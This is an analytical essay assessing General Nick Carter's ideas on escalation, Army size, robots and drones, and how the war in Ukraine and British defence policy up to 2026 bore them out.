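Cold War strategists pictured escalation as a ladder, on which each side could see roughly where it stood and what the next rung would be. Carter told MPs in 2021 that it was now more like a spider's web. A state might answer a cyber attack with a naval deployment, or increase its activity in cyberspace while pulling back its aircraft and sending calmer public messages. The two sides may disagree about whether such a response is an escalation. The state under attack may not even know who is responsible, because states can disguise what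 they do in cyberspace and in space.

He said in the IISS speech that the danger was growing because politics had become more bellicose, there were more regional conflicts, and few rules governed the new weapons and the new domains of cyber and space. In 2019 he had used Syria, where more than 1,000 armed groups and several outside powers were pursuing different aims, as an example of a regional conflict that could spread. He told the MPs that hypersonic and other new missiles were another cause, because they made it hard to understand how a crisis was escalating. In 2022 he told peers that it was very difficult to distinguish a conventional missile from a nuclear one, so a government under attack might assume the missile was nuclear.

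He also regretted the loss of arms control treaties, inspections and routine contact between the two sides. But he may have remembered the Cold War as safer than it was. In January 2018 he had told the story of a false alarm in 1979, when a night watch officer woke William Perry, later the US defence secretary, and Perry thought he was about to witness a nuclear holocaust.

He repeated these themes in his two best-known warnings. In the Sky News interview of November 2020, he said that regional conflicts could draw in more people and weapons until nobody could contain the fighting. When Haynes asked whether he meant another world war, he said it was a risk and people should be conscious of it. A year later, shortly before he retired, he told Times Radio that the risk of an accidental war with Russia was greater than at any time since the Cold War, because many of the old diplomatic tools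 had gone.

Carter did not name AI or autonomous weapons as a cause of escalation in his RUSI lectures of 2018 and 2019, the launch speech or the IISS speech, nor when he explained the danger to MPs and peers. He came closest in the charity talk, where he said that drones and mercenaries let rivals intervene "without the risk of entanglement". If machines make it cheaper and safer to intervene, governments may do it more often, and a British government with thousands of military robots would face the same temptation. Another danger would be armed machines reacting to each other faster than people can follow. Carter had most of the ideas behind this argument but did not connect them.

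### Could constant competition start a war?

A policy of constant competition may cause the escalation Carter feared. His paper calls for forces that are more assertive and "pre-emptive", and says that constraining an adversary may well involve combat. In the charity talk he said he wanted to hold Russia's "backyard at risk" in the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Arctic. British commanders might see an exercise there as deterrence, while Russian commanders see it as preparation for an attack and move their forces closer. Each side would then have new evidence that the other was dangerous.

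Carter accepted that the risk was real but thought holding back was worse. "We cannot afford to be passive in this competition", he told the International Relations and Defence Committee three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In his view, Britain's rivals would keep taking what they wanted below the threshold of war if Britain did nothing there. His paper gives "deterrence and de-escalation" as the overall aim and recommends channels of communication with adversaries, so that each side can avoid misreading the other.

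This is a reasonable case for competing, but it does little to help a commander judge when competing has gone too far. Carter said that Britain and Russia understood each other less well than they had in the Cold War. His paper also proposes that British forces be "selectively ambiguous", which is hard to reconcile with communication, one of his five Cs. Ambiguity can make an opponent cautious, but an opponent who cannot tell what a deployment is for may also strike first.

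## What became of his plans, and what did the war in Ukraine show?

Some of Carter's ideas became government policy in March 2021. That month Boris Johnson's government published the Integrated Review, its plan for foreign and security policy. The Defence Command Paper followed within days and applied the plan to the armed forces. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than a year later.

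### The 2021 defence plan

Carter told the International Relations and Defence Committee that the Command Paper was "fundamentally based upon" his Integrated Operating Concept. He had also helped to win the £24.1 billion settlement that funded it. He later said that some of the money went on catching up, but that he could not recall another time in a generation when the forces had also had money to invest. By May 2022 he thought inflation of nearly 10% had undermined the plan's financial assumptions.

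The Command Paper set aside £6.6 billion for research and development over four years. It also created a Ranger Regiment of four battalions to train and advise foreign troops and, if necessary, fight alongside them. The Rangers fitted Carter's idea that soldiers should compete abroad all the time.

Ministers paid for the new priorities partly by shrinking the Army. They cut its target size from about 82,000 full-time soldiers to 72,500, and its tank fleet from 227 to 148. They ordered nowhere near 30,000 robots to make up for these cuts.

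In November 2021 Carter told the House of Commons Defence Committee that it was logical to retire older equipment and invest the savings, because the equipment was not part of what he called the "sunrise vision". He named the C-130 transport aircraft, the Puma helicopter, the Warrior infantry vehicle and the Type 23 frigate. He accepted that retiring them meant taking some risk.

The Army risked retiring its old equipment before the new equipment worked. Ajax, the tracked vehicle central to Carter's strike brigades, had problems with noise and vibration. About 330 soldiers had taken part in its trials. When Mark Francois asked about those discharged with damaged hearing, Carter said there were five. Francois then asked whether he would want to go to war in a tank that made him deaf. "I think I already have done," said Carter, who had spent years in noisy older vehicles.

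The committee's own report on the Army's armour, *Obsolescent and outgunned*, published in March 2021, described "a woeful story of bureaucratic procrastination, military indecision, financial mismanagement and general ineptitude". The committee's chair, Tobias Ellwood, also objected to the loss of 10,000 soldiers, telling Carter that nobody could stabilise a country or deliver humanitarian aid with drones and AI. Carter did not dispute this, but answered that the forces should invest properly in their reserves. Earlier that year he had said that older equipment would stay relevant in smaller quantities, but it would be of little use if the quantities became too small to fight with.

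### Did the strike brigades cost the Army its armoured division?

Some critics blame Carter's strike brigades for the loss of the Army's armoured division. The first strike brigade was to replace one of three armoured infantry brigades, and the Army committed to Ajax and Boxer while its tanks and Warriors aged. In 2021, ministers dropped the strike brigades and cancelled the Warrior upgrade, which left the Army with neither the old division nor the new force. Francois called the division "mythical" at a House of Commons Defence Committee hearing (*Armed Forces Readiness*, 2023), and Carter did not contradict him.

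Carter told the same hearing that the trouble was much older. The Army had known since the 1990s that its Cold War vehicles would become dated, but it kept changing its mind about their replacements. It could not decide, for instance, between a vehicle light enough to fly in a C-130 and one that could fight enemy armour head-on. By Francois's count, the Army had not brought a major new armoured vehicle into service for 22 years. Carter accepted that this was partly the Army's fault and blamed a long argument between the armoured corps and the infantry. He was proud of settling the requirement for Boxer.

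This history makes it unfair to blame the strike brigades for the whole decline. But they were one more change of direction in an army that had already had too many, and ministers abandoned them before a single brigade was ready to fight. Peter Roberts, a defence researcher at the University of Exeter, said in 2024 that the Army had swapped between so many possible roles that it lacked the focus to invest in one and deliver it.

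### A war that Russia supposedly could not afford

When Carter launched his Concept in September 2020, he said that none of Britain's rivals could "afford to go to war as we define it". Seventeen months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and it was still fighting there in September 2026. By March 2025 Russia was losing about 30,000 killed and wounded a month, according to H.R. McMaster, the retired American general who interviewed Carter for the Hoover Institution (2025).

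Carter may have been right that Russia would lose more from the war than it could gain, but he was wrong to suggest that this would prevent the war. In May 2022 he told the International Relations and Defence Committee that his Concept did not "in any way" exclude what Russia was doing, because it also called for forces able to fight a major war. He also pointed out that he had warned about Russia in January 2018. He later recalled that people thought at the time that he had gone mad.

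Both points are fair, but they don't justify the 2020 statement. If a government believes its rivals can't risk open war, it has less reason to keep a large army at home. In 2023 Carter also admitted that Britain had not appreciated how hollow the Russian army was before the invasion, and had perhaps been guilty of "bigging it up".

### Mass and armour

Carter had said in March 2021 that concentrated mass could be a weakness. After the invasion, his former colleagues mostly stressed the danger of having too little mass. General Mark Carleton-Smith, who had wanted "boots and bots" in 2020, called for more troops in April 2022, according to The National's *British Army chief calls for UK to invest in a larger army* (2022). In an interview quoted in UK Defence Journal's *Head of the British Army says that it is too small*, he said an army of 73,000 was too small and called the figure "just a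 price point".

General Patrick Sanders, a later head of the Army, called mass "still indispensable". In Breaking Defense's *With an eye on Ukraine* (2023), he wondered what would have happened if the Army had sold its armour in the first days of the war to buy one-way attack drones or the Bayraktar TB2. Azerbaijan used the TB2, a large Turkish drone, in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, which Carter had cited as a sign of the future. The TB2 also did well early in Ukraine but then struggled against Russian air defences, so an army that had reorganised around it would soon have had to reorganise again.

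General Sir Richard Barrons, another retired commander, said in Forces News' *Two years of all-out war in Ukraine shows size matters* that breaking through a defence like Russia's in southern Ukraine still takes "really big concentrations of forces".

Carter still identified the danger correctly. Hundreds of vehicles gathered for a breakthrough are an easy target for enemy drones, but a force spread out for protection may be too weak to break through anywhere. By September 2026 traditional armoured manoeuvre had effectively stopped, according to RUSI's *The Future of War*, an interview with David Petraeus, the retired American general and former CIA director. A dense zone of surveillance and attack drones had replaced it along the front. The dispersed, fast-moving force Carter recommended has not been shown to overcome this danger.

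His preference for mobility over armour has fared worse, because a drone can follow a fast vehicle just as well as a slow one. Carter himself told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that "we still require tanks", and that having only a couple of regiments of them was "not a good place to be" (*The implications of the war in Ukraine for the UK's ground forces*, 2024).

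In November 2026 he went further in an article for the *Telegraph*, according to *Британский генерал Картер предложил новый формат сдерживания России* (Tyulyubaeva, 2026), a report for the Russian state outlet Vesti. He proposed turning the Baltic states into a "military porcupine", with bunkers, anti-tank obstacles and fortified positions under constant electronic watch and backed by weapons ready to strike. As head of the Army he had wanted a brigade that could drive 2,000 km to the Baltic, but he now put much more weight on defences built there in advance.

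### Drones, data and hiding

The war has best supported Carter's views on hiding and finding targets. In his 2025 interview with McMaster, he said that drones, satellites and publicly available information had made it "much harder to hide than it ever was". He said the challenge was then to strike whatever had been found as quickly as possible, which was why software and AI mattered.

Two years earlier, in the Hoover Institution's *International Security and Defense* (2023), Carter had described how this worked in Ukraine. He said the Ukrainians drew information from commercial satellites, turned it into intelligence about targets in real time, and used "Uber technologies" to manoeuvre their artillery. Software can match a target with a gun in range, much as a taxi app matches a passenger with a nearby car, so the guns can stay scattered instead of lining up in a battery for the enemy to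 find. Carter told MPs that the company Helsing was supplying AI to help interpret the data, and he called the result the first example of "data-driven combat".

Roberts was much less impressed by the digital side of the war. He told peers that the Ukrainian defence had relied on "bicycle riders and bits of paper", and that the digitised battlefield was "fantasy". He said "multi-domain integration", the official name for the joined-up fighting Carter wanted, meant "absolutely nothing". The two men may partly have been describing different stages of the war, since Roberts was talking about Ukraine's slow defence against an invasion and Carter about its later targeting of artillery. Roberts's example is still a useful warning that an army needs to be able to fight when its network fails.

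The war in Ukraine has used cheap uncrewed machines on a far larger scale than Carter predicted. Uncrewed systems now cause nearly 90% of Russia's killed and wounded at the front, according to the RUSI interview with Petraeus, and Ukraine makes around eight million drones a year. At that rate, it takes less than a day and a half to make 30,000, the number of robots Carter suggested the British Army might have. Ukrainian engineers update the software weekly and the hardware every few weeks.

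No Western procurement system matches that pace. Carter had complained about slow procurement since his time in office. Edward Stringer, a former director of operations at the Ministry of Defence, said in Forces News' *Ukraine did in a year what we should have done already* that the Ukrainians had done within a year all the things "we were writing about five years ago". This suggests that British officers such as Carter were promoting good ideas but that the ministry struggled to act on them.

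### Empty ammunition stores

In his 2019 RUSI lecture, Carter had warned about thin stocks and a reliance on just-in-time supply. He told MPs in 2023 that in June 2018, in his first days as CDS, he had asked the prime minister, Theresa May, and the chancellor for emergency money, and had won it by showing them how limited the stockpiles were.

The war showed that he had been right. In May 2023 he said that an American factory could make at most 11,000 artillery shells a month, while Ukraine was firing 7,000 a week. At that rate, Ukraine would use up the factory's monthly output in eleven days. The MP John Spellar said that NATO exercises had shown Britain running out of munitions after about five days of serious fighting, and asked why the country had got this so wrong. Carter blamed years of putting efficiency before resilience, when "stockpiles were dirty words", but said he had no real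 answer.

The subject is uncomfortable for Carter, who spent more than seven years leading first the Army and then the armed forces. He pointed out the problem, but stockpiles were still nearly empty when he left.

### What he now says about the size of the Army

Carter has changed his public position most on the size of the Army. When the government announced in March 2021 that it would cut the Army to 72,500, he said that what mattered was lethality and relevance. Fourteen months later he told peers that the cut was not a risk that "sat comfortably with me", and in 2023 he told MPs that he would have preferred to keep the Army at 82,000. "At the moment, the Army is the weakest service," he said. Serving officers are expected to support ministers' decisions in public, so his later statements are probably closer to what he thought all along.

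He explained his reasoning to the International Relations and Defence Committee. An army consists of the troops who fight and the organisation that recruits, trains and supplies them. The organisation can shrink only so far, so further cuts fall on the fighting troops. If 40,000 of the 82,000 soldiers were needed to keep the organisation running, a cut of 9,500 would be about 12% of the whole Army but 23% of those who fight.

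Carter said that an army can trim 5% or 10% but must redesign itself if it loses 20%. He put the latest cut at "nearly 20%", but it was about 12%. By his own rule, the case for a complete redesign was weaker than he claimed, though the argument about fixed overheads still holds.

He told the peers that the Army probably needed about 80,000 soldiers to provide NATO with a division. This is very hard to reconcile with his March 2020 podcast, in which he imagined an army with 40,000 regulars in ten years' time. He said reservists could fill some of the gap, but he did not offer robots as a substitute for the missing soldiers at any of his three hearings between 2022 and 2024.

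In 2021 Carter used the word "mass" for a formation of two piloted aircraft and 110 drones. In 2024 he defined it as "the number of human beings", as distinct from capability. He was arguing that NATO's armies had enough people between them, and Roberts had objected that they could no longer easily share ammunition or even drinking water.

Technology may also increase the number of people an army needs. Roberts told the committee that about three people supported each front-line soldier in the Second World War, and that in modern combat the ratio was moving towards five or even ten. Drones need people to repair, charge and reprogram them, and to bring up replacements.

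When asked in 2024 what the Army lacked, Carter listed tanks, much more artillery, air defence, electronic warfare, ammunition, and drones "down to the lowest tactical levels". Roberts agreed, and called these things "addendums, not replacements". If Roberts is right, the war has undermined the financial logic of sunset and sunrise, because the Army would have to buy the drones and keep the tanks. Carter admitted he had no clever way to find the money.

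### Where things stood in late 2026

The Army was slow to buy attack drones of its own. In September 2023 Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, Carter's successor as CDS, pointed out that Britain was giving Ukraine hundreds of one-way attack drones and asked, "where are our one-way attack drone regiments?" (The National, *Lesson from Ukraine is UK needs more drones, military chief says*, 2023). Ten months later he was still asking for battalions of these drones (Harding, *British Army 'not as strong as we could be'*, 2024). Major General Charles Collins, a senior Army staff officer, also listed drones among the Army's weaknesses (Shephard Media, *Senior UK general says Ukraine war lessons should reshape defence priorities*). He blamed the Army's long focus on fighting insurgents and terrorists.

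Policy has since moved towards Carter's position on machines, but not on cutting troop numbers. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 kept the regular Army at about 73,000. For land warfare, it proposed a mix of 20% crewed platforms, 40% reusable uncrewed ones and 40% "consumables", a category that includes shells and missiles as well as one-way drones. Kohanets reported in *Ukraine War Is Rewriting Warfare With AI, Drones, and Robots* that in February 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, spoke of a "revolution in military affairs".

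The government then provided the money in its Defence Investment Plan, published in the summer of 2026. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) lists £5 billion for drones, over £5 billion for AI and £1.8 billion for a "Digital Targeting Web", a network to connect sensors with weapons. These sums cover all the armed forces. Together they make up about 4% of the £298 billion the plan allots over four years, which is a serious investment but not one that builds the forces around robots.

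How close this comes to 30,000 robots depends on what counts as a robot. If the term covers only ground vehicles that the Army keeps for years, like the 56 bomb disposal machines it ordered in 2017, 30,000 is still very far off. If every small drone counts, £5 billion could buy far more than 30,000, even after paying for larger aircraft.

One-way attack drones don't belong in an army's headcount. The 2025 review put them in the same category as shells, which armies don't include in theirs. A stock of 30,000 might not last a week of heavy fighting.

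Carter's total of 120,000 was used again in January 2024, but without the robots. Sanders said that within three years it should be credible to talk of a British Army of 120,000, made up of regulars, reservists and former soldiers, according to the Kyiv Independent's *General*. He said that even this would not be enough.

The *Integrated Operating Concept* has been withdrawn, and its Ministry of Defence web page lists no direct successor. In practice the 2025 review now sets the direction, with a "NATO first" policy and a plan for an "Integrated Force". The Integrated Force keeps Carter's main idea about how the services should fight together, but "NATO first" gives less weight to competing around the world.

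Government policy on human control is still loose. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" but does not fix how many people that means or when they must act. In 2025 Carter said that faster strikes would raise big ethical questions, including how many human beings would be "in the loop", but he did not give a number. If a targeting network cuts the time between finding a target and hitting it to a minute, the officer responsible has less than a minute to notice a mistake, such as that the target is an ambulance.
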